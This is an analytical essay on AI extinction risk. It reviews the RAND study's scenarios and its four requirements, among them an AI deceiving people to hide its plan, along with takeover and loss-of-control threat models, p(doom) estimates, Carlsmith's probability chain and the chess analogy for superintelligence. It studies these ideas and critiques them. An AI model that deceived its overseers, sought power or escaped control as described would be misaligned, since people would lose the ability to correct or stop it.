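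The RAND report calls deliberately heating the planet "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The wording is cautious because the hypothesis was about AI, and the researchers admit that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental. Of the three methods, this one has the clearest way of reaching everyone but the weakest connection to AI, since a state might manage it with ordinary chemical engineers.

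The AI would also have to organise production of the gases on a huge scale while hiding its purpose, its actions and their effects from international monitoring. If people noticed in time, they could close the factories. The heating might be impossible to reverse after the release, but making the gases and warming the planet would take years, so this would be a single event only in the loose sense that a slow pandemic is.

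### Combining methods

An AI that wanted to kill everyone could combine methods. The RAND researchers acknowledge that a capable attacker might use one to kill the survivors of another. Each method could then be less lethal than it would need to be alone.

How many more people a second method of killing would reach depends on who survives the first. Suppose that two methods each miss one person in a thousand. If people who escape the first are no more likely than anyone else to escape the second, one person in a million survives both, or about 8,200 of the world's 8.2 billion people. But if the same remote communities escape both, 8.2 million people survive. Remoteness protects against bombs as well as disease, so the number of survivors would probably be much closer to 8.2 million unless the AI deliberately searched for those communities.

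ÓhÉigeartaigh considers combinations the most plausible way for pathogens to contribute to extinction. He still concludes that "total human extinction remains a very high bar", even for several of the threats in his review combined.

### The four requirements

From the three scenarios, Vermeer and his colleagues derived four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the aim of causing human extinction;
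- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't discover the plan;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

They concluded that an AI missing even one of the four would fail. But Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

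The first requirement is the most debatable. The researchers say that none of their scenarios could cause extinction by accident, which is convincing for a secret programme to heat the planet. But the indifferent superintelligence that Yudkowsky fears could cause extinction without intending to, by pursuing a goal that conflicts with human life. The RAND study doesn't rule this out, because it covers only three methods, all of which someone would have to use deliberately.

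Physical control may get easier as robots become common. In a separate paper, RAND warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. The AI would still have to take over the robots, not just reason about them.

The last requirement best explains why killing billions differs from killing everyone. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra proposes a milestone at which AI systems could survive, reproduce and expand indefinitely without humans. She considers this a condition for AI to cause full extinction. In a published debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she guesses that sustaining the world's AI systems currently takes tens of millions of people.

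If that guess is right, an AI today could in theory keep running after 99% of humanity died, since 82 million people would remain, but not after everyone died. The right people would have to survive in the right places. Lee points out that if the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. He also argues that much of the knowledge in chip factories isn't written down, and that restarting the industry without its workers might take decades. A catastrophe that killed people at random would almost certainly break a supply chain the AI needs long before it killed 99% of them.

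Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance within 20 years below 10%, and his median estimate is 50 years. They disagree mostly about how quickly robots will become as cheap, durable and dexterous as human workers, and about whether a superintelligent AI could invent something better than robots.

Cotra also worries about the period before AI becomes fully self-sufficient. If an AI needed only hundreds or thousands of people, it might rely on people it had coerced or who had willingly joined it. It could then kill nearly everyone else. As in Clymer's story, some people would survive.

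### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory accepts that it is hard to kill everyone directly, but argues that an AI wouldn't have to. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in a territory. They show enough strength that people stop resisting. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's nine million inhabitants. The Observatory argues that an AI with that kind of control over the world could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

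The Dutch case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Dutch could expect most of the population to survive occupation. People who knew that surrender meant everyone's death would have little reason to stop fighting. The AI would therefore have to hide its aim, or adopt it only after taking power. The Observatory partly answers this by suggesting that an AI could use the media to manipulate what people believe, and hire anyone whose help it needed.

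An AI would be much more likely to kill everyone if it had a long time to find survivors. Dispersion helps people survive a fast attack, and an isolated community can survive a pandemic by keeping strangers away for a year or two. These defenses would be much less useful against an AI that controlled the world's ports, satellites and factories and could search for centuries with nobody else fighting it.

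The Observatory also objects that Vermeer and his colleagues limited a much more intelligent system to methods they had come up with themselves. This is a fair reason not to treat their study as proof that extinction is nearly impossible. But an unknown method would still have to reach people in remote places.

### What happens after a takeover

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt considers how many people would die if AI systems working against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power. He guesses that about half of the people alive would die, on average across the possible outcomes, and that there is a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years.

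Greenblatt attributes most of the extinction risk, about 15 of those 25 percentage points, to industrial expansion after the takeover, for example if the AI boiled the oceans or used up the living world for energy and materials. The takeover itself accounts for about four points, and the chance that the AI actively wants people dead accounts for about another four.

Greenblatt doesn't expect extinction in most cases because keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month. Even a very slight preference for human survival might therefore be enough. He thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that the AI would have some reason to spare people, either from its training or because someone else would reward it for doing so. A reader who accepted much of his reasoning put the chance that the AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction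 far more likely.

Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, disagrees for another reason. He argues that people are unlikely to die passively as industry spreads around them, because they would fight back unless the AI disempowered everyone almost instantly. He therefore expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, with little in between.

Greenblatt and Levin expect different numbers of deaths, but neither treats the number killed at the start as a reliable guide to whether humanity survives. If *L* is a lasting loss of control and *E* is extinction, the probability of extinction has two parts:

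P(*E*) = P(*L*) × P(*E* given *L*) + P(not *L*) × P(*E* given not *L*)

Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar split between outcomes that follow a catastrophe and those that don't. The RAND results suggest that the second part is small, at least for nuclear war and disease, because people who still have control can isolate themselves, make repairs and fight back. They provide much less evidence about the first part. An AI that met all four of RAND's requirements would almost certainly be beyond human control already, unless it was working for people who wanted everyone dead.

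ÓhÉigeartaigh likewise calls loss of control the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction. But the term also covers milder events. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, a different RAND team, applies it to any situation in which oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. People might still contain such an incident. To cause extinction, the loss of control would have to last long enough for the AI to operate without humans and reach the survivors.

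Extinction by AI is hard to describe as a single event. A sudden attack might kill billions within weeks, but the AI would usually need months or years beforehand to gain control and would then have to deal with the survivors. The step that decided the outcome might kill nobody, so someone watching only for a sudden rise in deaths could miss it. Stanford FSI's *Today's AI Threat* also calls it misleading to compare AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear strike, though its argument is about today's AI rather than superintelligence. A simultaneous killing like the one in Yudkowsky's essay would avoid this sequence only if a weapon reached everyone on its first use and the AI already no longer needed people.

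Which step is considered decisive also affects which precautions make sense. Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. The first three would make particular attacks harder whether or not AI was involved, but an AI that had already taken control could undo them or choose another method. Safety research is the only one of the four aimed at preventing an AI from taking control.

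Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development, arguing that people greatly value its benefits and shouldn't give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. The Observatory thinks this understates the danger. The RAND study can't settle that dispute because it didn't estimate how likely an AI would be to try to kill everyone.

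## Estimating how likely a scenario is

A scenario can contain all seven parts and still be very unlikely. To estimate its probability, someone has to judge how likely each step is and then combine the judgements. People make predictable mistakes when they do this, some of which make a catastrophe seem more likely than it is and some less likely.

### Why a detailed story seems more likely

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave 142 students a short description of a woman called Linda. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option was chosen by 85% of the students (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983).

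That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Judging the combination more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. The students seem to have judged how well each statement fitted Linda. Feminism fits her, so mentioning it makes the statement sound more plausible, even though it rules out the possibility that Linda is a bank teller but not a feminist.

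Money and training in statistics make this mistake less common but don't eliminate it. When Tversky and Kahneman offered participants a choice of bets on Linda, 56% still bet that she was a feminist bank teller rather than simply a bank teller. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake. Doctors did worse when ranking a patient's possible symptoms, and in 91% of cases rated an unlikely symptom together with a typical one as more probable than the unlikely symptom alone.

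Another of the experiments, which Eliezer Yudkowsky retells in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, is closer to a scenario about AI. In July 1982, 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress were split into two groups. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year, and the other estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations in that year. The second group gave higher probabilities, although their statement required both events to happen.

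A more charitable explanation for this result is that an analyst who hadn't thought of Poland might have learned of a realistic way for relations to break down. That would be a good reason to raise their estimate of how likely a breakdown was. Similarly, a scenario about AI can reasonably make readers more worried by describing a route they had overlooked. But the route can't be more probable than the outcome it leads to.

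In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky advises asking where each detail of a forecast comes from. In *AI 2027*, for example, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using its suspect model, but the story would continue the same way after a 7–3 vote. An estimate of this step's probability should therefore include every version that leads to the same outcome. Otherwise almost any story would seem practically impossible, because nobody can predict details such as the exact margin of a vote.

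### Multiplying steps and adding routes

The probability of a whole scenario is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

P(all five steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × … × P(step 5 given steps 1 to 4)

If a scenario requires five steps and each has a 50% chance, the scenario has about a 3% chance. If each has an 80% chance, it has about a 33% chance. A scenario can therefore be unlikely even when every step seems quite likely.

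But there may be several ways to reach the same outcome, and each one adds to the total. Suppose that there are five routes to mass death, each with five steps at 50%. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is about 15%. If they share their first four steps and differ only in the last, the total is only about 6%:

| Case | Chance of the outcome |
|---|---|
| One route, five steps at 50% each | 3% |
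| One route, five steps at 80% each | 33% |
| Five independent routes, each with five steps at 50% | 15% |
| Five routes that share four steps at 50%, each with its own last step at 50% | 6% |

In the last case, adding more endings could not raise the total above 6.25%, the chance that all four shared steps happen. This matters for claims that a superintelligent AI would have countless ways to kill people. It might choose among pathogens, drones and methods that nobody has thought of, but somebody would first have to build it, it would need goals that conflict with human survival, and people would have to lose control of it. A false missile warning and a terrorist with a pathogen share far fewer steps, so their combined probability is closer to the sum of the two.

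Each step's probability must also be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Suppose that staff miss 10% of the dangerous mistakes made by the AI agent in charge of a chemical plant, and that the safety equipment fails 10% of the time. Multiplying the two gives a 1% chance that a dangerous mistake gets past both. But a company that has stopped checking the agent's work may have stopped maintaining the equipment too. If the equipment fails in half of the cases that the staff miss, the correct figure is 5%.

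The correction can also lower the estimate. If an AI system made a clumsy first attempt to escape, people would be more alert, and the later steps would be less likely than they seemed beforehand.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known calculation of this kind for AI is in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He split the scenario into six steps that would all have to happen by 2070, and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones had happened.

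| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and that beats the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
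| Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, with very damaging results | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost its power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These figures multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Changing only the two 40% steps in the table to 60% would be enough to do that, giving about 12%.

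Carlsmith gives these numbers, which he doesn't claim are precise, because a phrase like "significant risk" can mean a wide range of probabilities and because numbers help people find where they disagree. For example, someone who thinks the total should be 1% has to say which step's estimate is too high.

The main objection, which Carlsmith himself discusses, is that the estimate depends on how many steps the author chooses. People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so each additional step tends to lower the total. Someone who never gives any step more than 90% will give a five-step argument at most a 59% chance, a ten-step version of the same argument at most 35%, and a twenty-step version at most 12%. Authors do choose different steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) makes much the same argument as Carlsmith but arranges the claims differently,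 and lists as a separate precondition that some AI systems know what they are and whether they are still in training.

This is nearly the opposite of the error people made with Linda. People tend to overestimate how likely a story is when they hear it whole, but may underestimate it when they break it into steps. One way to check is to merge two steps and estimate their combined probability directly. Someone who gave each step 80% should give the pair 64%. If the pair seems more like 80%, at least one of the original estimates was too low.

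Carlsmith says he tried to keep his figures consistent and to roughly account for such biases. He also describes the estimates based on his premises as lower bounds, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe by another route even if some of the premises were false.

None of the six steps includes people dying. The last step is humanity permanently losing its power, which might or might not involve killing people. So even the most careful published step-by-step estimate does not give the chance of mass death.

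### What the experts forecast

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran it in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts could see one another's answers and reasons and revise their own. The survey covered 24 risks. For each risk they had relevant knowledge of, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030.

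If companies and governments carried on without new measures aimed at AI, experts on average put the chance of catastrophic harm at 21.5% from "dangerous capabilities" and 21.0% from weapons and cyberattacks. Their average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. When the experts assumed practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the two highest estimates fell to about 12%, and all 24 remained at 5% or more.

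These alarming numbers cover more than mass death. Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, for example to democracy. That explains how false information could get 12.8%. An expert who expected a $150 billion cyberattack with no deaths and one who expected a pandemic would both have put points in the catastrophic category. Scribner nevertheless used a chart of these figures to illustrate an article on how AI could kill everyone.

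Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts for the overall probability of a catastrophe, and they warn against inferring it from the 24 figures. The University of Queensland (2026) announced that the experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years, without mentioning that this figure applied to each of 18 separate risks. If the figures are taken at face value, the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the highest of them, 21.5%. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%. But they aren't independent, and an AI-assisted biological attack would fit into at least two of the categories.

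The panel may also have been unusually worried. Only 20% of the people whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey, and other respondents volunteered. The respondents were specialists in AI risk, rating the risks they know best. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting events, mostly in politics and economics.

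In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the two groups directly in a four-month tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 superforecasters and experts debated in teams and revised their forecasts. Hadshar (2023) describes the tournament in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* An event counted as an AI catastrophe only if it killed about 800 million people. The median superforecaster put the chance of one by 2030 at 0.01%, and the median AI expert put it at 0.35%. For human extinction caused by AI by 2100, the medians were 0.38% and 3%.

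The months of debate did little to close the gap. That is a bad sign for anyone hoping to settle the question by getting clever people to talk to each other. (The Institute's biosecurity surveys found wide disagreement too.)

### Stated values of p(doom)

Most of the figures in the news come from individuals. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who founded AMI Labs, gives no number. Scribner quotes him as saying that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", but this is hard to interpret without knowing how likely he thinks a nuclear holocaust is.

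| Who and when | Estimate | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10% | Human extinction | Within ten years |
| Hinton, August 2026 | 10–20% | Human extinction | No date |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | No date |
| LeCun, quoted in September 2026 | Less likely than a nuclear holocaust | "Doom" | No date |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | More than 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 |
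| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | 3% | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | 0.38% | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks | A million deaths, a $100 billion loss or comparable harm | 2030 |

Most of these rows can't be compared with each other. Amodei's figure is higher than Hinton's, but Amodei may be less worried about extinction, since his figure covers very bad outcomes, many of which would leave people alive. Even the highest figure in the last column of forecasts for 2030 could come from someone who expects no deaths.

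Hubinger's estimate for extinction within ten years is more than three times the experts' estimate for extinction by 2100, and more than 26 times the superforecasters'. These estimates conflict, because extinction within ten years would also be extinction by 2100. Some of the difference may come from the four years between the estimates, when AI improved greatly.

The numbers also sound more exact than they are. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Axios suggests that people inside an AI company can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while the public interprets it as they would the probability of a plane crash.

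Some warnings are conditional, so they don't give the overall probability of a catastrophe. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and says that "most people could die" if that happens. To work out a p(doom) from this, a reader would also need the chance that somebody builds such a system and the chance that losing control of it leads to those deaths, neither of which is in Christiano's statement.

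### What a record on AI progress is worth

Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, but many people have made predictions about AI that can be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

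The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the prize problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% that September.

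Forecasters haven't always been so far off. In a survey that Epoch AI scored, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The clearest failure was on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. That error is concerning because hacking ability matters for several of the scenarios.

The superforecasters' errors about AI progress give some reason to raise their estimates of extinction risk, because people who expected dangerous AI to arrive late would have allowed less time for it to do harm. But those errors affect only the steps that depend on progress. In Carlsmith's chain, someone who now treated the first two steps as certain would get about 10% instead of 5%. The other four steps are about alignment, power and human responses, and a score on a mathematics test is very weak evidence about them.

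The same limit applies to the superforecasters. Suppose one of them reached 0.38% by giving dangerous AI a 20% chance of arriving this century and a 1.9% chance of causing extinction if it did. Learning that such AI was certain to arrive would raise the estimate to 1.9%, which is five times as high but still far below Hubinger's figure. To agree with him, the superforecaster would also have to raise their estimate of how likely such AI is to cause extinction once it arrives.

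Some evidence even favours the superforecasters. Todd notes that he and most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or GDP by now. People who badly underestimated AI's capabilities were therefore right about at least one of its effects on the world, and a forecast of mass death is also about an effect rather than a capability. I would give this comparison limited weight, because an economy changes through millions of separate decisions, while a catastrophe might need only a few.

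Waiting won't show which estimate is right either. Someone who puts the risk of extinction over the next ten years at 0.4% and someone who puts it at 10% both expect humanity to survive. Survival would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower estimate, since it is about 1.1 times as probable on that estimate as on the higher one (99.6% against 90%). Extinction would be much stronger evidence for the higher estimate, but no one would be alive to use it.

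Better forecasting tools may help estimate the individual steps. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. He lists conditional questions, about what would happen if something else happened first, among the remaining challenges. Estimating a chain of steps means answering conditional questions.

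### Separating the storytellers from the underwriters

All of these methods start with an outcome or a list of risks, so they may miss disasters that nobody has imagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to extend the list and quantify the risks on it. The paper divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. An analyst who looks only at the first group will tend to assume that the worst disaster so far is about as bad as a disaster can be.

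Their procedure uses two teams. One writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, including who acts at each point and where a different decision would have prevented it. The other is made up of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers. They estimate how often such an event would happen and how much harm it would do. An agency combines the underwriters' estimates with data on real events, publishes the result and asks for another account.

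In the simplest version, the expected harm per year is a sum over all the scenarios:

expected harm = Σ (events per year × harm per event)

A disaster that kills 40,000 people once in 200 years adds 200 expected deaths a year, while one that kills five million once in 5,000 years adds 1,000. An analyst who ignored the second disaster because it had never happened would leave out most of the expected deaths.

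Carpenter and colleagues separate the people who write scenarios from the underwriters who estimate their likelihood, because people who have just written a frightening story are badly placed to judge how likely it is. An independent underwriter can read the same story and decide that it will almost never happen. This is a sensible guard against the conjunction fallacy, but perhaps an incomplete one, because the underwriters still read a vivid, detailed story, and expertise did not protect the doctors and professional analysts in Tversky and Kahneman's studies. It would probably help to show some underwriters only the outcome and compare their estimates with those of underwriters who read the whole story.

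The idea has a precedent in American terrorism insurance. The government gives insurers a detailed description of an attack that has never happened, and they have to estimate what it would cost them. But they don't have to estimate how likely the attack is, which is the harder part of the problem for AI.

The method has other difficulties, several of which Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge. The estimates are not checked against real events, so a mistake can survive many rounds. The basic model treats disasters as separate, but one can trigger another. The writers may keep returning to dramatic or familiar stories. Publishing the stories could give ideas to malicious people, and a hostile AI system might choose something that nobody had written about. For that reason, Carpenter and colleagues think some of the work should stay private.

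They also warn governments not to ban a technology just because someone has imagined a way it could end the world. The method seems best suited to disasters that kill thousands or perhaps millions of people, where underwriters can at least draw on past epidemics, blackouts and wars. Underwriters would have no past losses to work from when estimating the risk of extinction, so their estimate might be no better than anyone else's p(doom).

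## Whether a credible warning needs a scenario

Coxon found specific scenarios hard to convey, but some people who share his fears think he doesn't need them. They argue that anyone who knows one side is far more capable can predict that side will win, even without knowing how it will do so. Critics reply that nobody can check or act on a prediction of mass death that leaves out how people would die.

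### Predicting the result without the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that it is possible to predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. His example is a chess game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to foresee either man's moves, and his best guess at the next move would be the same whoever was playing. But because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he can predict that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won.

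In his other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict the friend's turns, but he expects to reach the airport. For this he only needs to know that the friend wants to get him there, plans well enough and knows the city.

According to this argument, people who guess how a superintelligent AI would kill them will probably guess wrong, because to work out its best plan they would have to plan as well as it does.

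Chess also shows how large a gap in ability can be. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives the chess program Stockfish a rating of 3700, while the highest human rating ever is 2882. Under the rating system, a player who is *D* points ahead can expect an average score per game of

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

With a lead of 818 points, the expected score *E* is about 0.99 per game, so the best human in history would score about one point in 110 games, probably from two draws.

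The chess engine Stockfish beats every human player, but it has blind spots. In one constructed position, it evaluates the position as winning for White, though a beginner can see that neither side can make progress. An AI could likewise be much better than people overall without being better at everything, which is a good answer to critics who think that an AI that makes silly mistakes can't be dangerous.

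### Where the comparison with chess breaks down

People expect Kasparov to beat ordinary masters because his track record shows he can, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out. In the chess parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, one player argues that a professional who has played three times as many games can't be that much better, since the most important lessons come first. A young woman asks if he would like to bet a lot of money on it. Her reply is persuasive only because anyone can look up how such games turn out. No superintelligent AI has ever fought humanity, so there are no results to look up.

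Chess also has fixed rules, and Yudkowsky limits his claim to what happens "within the confines of the chess board". Outside chess, the lack of fixed rules could help either the AI or the people opposing it. An AI might use a method nobody has thought of, but people can cut off its electricity or change the laws it operates under. An essay on the computer science blog Windows on Theory argues that, unlike in chess, people can and will use all the tools they have. Those tools could include other AI systems, if they stay on the human side.

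Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a November 2025 event in which strong players faced a version of the chess program Leela that started each game with one rook fewer than its opponent. Leela won 18 of the 31 games, drew eight and lost five. It played quickly, often in up to 12 games at once on a home computer, while its opponents each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Every human who won played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by another chess program.

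Skill can therefore make up for a serious material disadvantage, but only up to a point. The tournament report estimates that an international master, two ranks below world-class players, would break even against Leela if Leela played without a rook. People also do worse when they have less time to think. In games of about three minutes a side, the same version of Leela scored 39 wins, 11 draws and nine losses against grandmasters from the world's top 50. If real conflicts work similarly, people would do much better in one that lasted years than in one that was over in days.

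By December 2025, Leela's programs had played more than a million games with such handicaps. Chess players therefore know roughly how much missing material greater skill can make up for, but nobody has a similar estimate for a conflict between AI and humanity. An AI that depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs might be at a much greater disadvantage than a chess player missing a rook. It might also acquire those things before any conflict began, as it does in *AI 2027*. The essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* takes chess as a lesson that "superintelligence is not omnipotence", although its author would bet their life savings on the program AlphaZero against all the world's grandmasters working together.

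The chess argument is good evidence that people may be unable to foresee how a more capable opponent would win. It doesn't show that the opponent would win, which depends on each side's resources and how long the conflict lasts.

### The charge of vagueness

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, complain that AI safety researchers mostly discuss loss of control in "comparatively vague and *a priori* terms", reasoning from general principles. In their view, this work shows that a catastrophe is conceivable but doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Their example is a 2025 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, which warns that a superintelligent AI's goals could clash with human interests but doesn't specify how the AI would then cause large-scale damage.

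Dubber and Lazar also think that vague warnings can backfire. Unless AI suddenly becomes much more capable, a reader could conclude that society can safely wait for clearer signs of danger. Yudkowsky would answer that a sudden jump is one of the things he fears, and that clear signs may come too late. That answer is less useful to people who expect slower progress, because they would have time to act on a more specific warning.

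Their own scenario involves military AI agents that carry out cyberattacks without supervision and then escape control. It doesn't require superintelligence, and it leads to specific recommendations, such as equipping critical infrastructure with backups that work without computers. A critic who doubts that such an attack would kill millions, for the reasons that apply to other cyberattacks, can still understand the purpose of the backups.

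Vague warnings may also fail to move people. In *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, Mudd writes that people can picture the mushroom clouds of nuclear war and the hospitals and morgues of a pandemic, but losing control of a superintelligence remains abstract. She draws on the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima that people had become able to produce things whose effects they couldn't imagine. They could know that millions might die without feeling that the danger was real. A scenario can help people imagine the danger, but its vivid details can also lead them to judge it more likely than the general outcome it illustrates, an error called the conjunction fallacy.

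### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the idea of intelligence behind the chess argument. They call "intelligence" and "superintelligence" slippery concepts and propose separating capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to change its surroundings (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). In chess the two are almost the same, because a player who finds the best move can always play it. Outside chess, an AI might find an excellent plan but lack the money, machines or permission to carry it out.

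In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor also said on a podcast that even capable systems gain power in the world only if people and institutions make certain choices. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by dkalish, explains that people who fear superintelligence tend to assume that power follows from capability, so they concentrate on keeping control of the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation.

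Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar distinction and list what a system's power depends on:

effective power = *F*(*c*, *a*, *r*, *d*, *k*; *η*)

Here *c* is the system's cognitive capabilities, *a* its autonomy, *r* its resources, *d* the authority that people have delegated to it, and *k* its coordination with other systems and people. *η* covers its surroundings, including any controls. Nobody can calculate a result because the function *F* is unspecified, but the list includes factors that a benchmark score leaves out. For example, a mediocre system that can send commands to a power grid may be more dangerous than a brilliant one that can only answer questions.

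*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by Kokotajlo's group at the AI Futures Project, compares intelligence to size. Size is also hard to define precisely, yet everyone agrees that a jumbo jet is bigger than a person. The comparison shows that it makes sense to call one system far more intelligent than another, but not that intelligence brings power.

The project's point about adoption is a better reply. The project argues that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads, more than cautious hospitals or government offices do. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says that this mostly bypassed their institutions. People may therefore give AI power quickly without any formal decision to do so. However, a doctor who asks for a second opinion still makes the decision, and this gives an AI much less power than control of factories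 or weapons would. The reply also describes who would hand over power and why, which are some of the steps critics ask for.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't offer scenarios of their own. Asked what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, they reply that such forecasts make sense only to those who already expect superintelligence. They think the future depends too much on human choices to be forecast this way. They note that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast was "eerily accurate" about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, as he later conceded. That record is a good reason to distrust the later steps of any scenario, where people die. One of their own predictions now looks doubtful too. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events, but by 2026 AI forecasters were matching or beating the best humans on ordinary questions.

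### Doubts about motive

Other critics distrust the people who give the warnings. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that the arguments "just don't really hold water" (in ABC News). He called them science fiction and said they appeal to AI companies because they help recruit certain kinds of people. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) argues that technology leaders benefit in another way, by presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it.

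The science writer Philip Ball argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators and that most of their predictions have been wrong. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he adds that journalists accepted Coxon's and Hubinger's claims with too little scrutiny because they assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. He thinks the industry's framing of the debate matters much more than the exact probabilities.

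These doubts matter most for a general warning, which relies heavily on the reader's trust in whoever gives it. Suppose a reader puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, and an insider has a 60% chance of giving a warning if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it isn't. Hearing the warning should raise the reader's estimate to 24%. If company culture or self-interest would lead the insider to give a warning half the time even without real danger, the estimate should rise only to about 6%.

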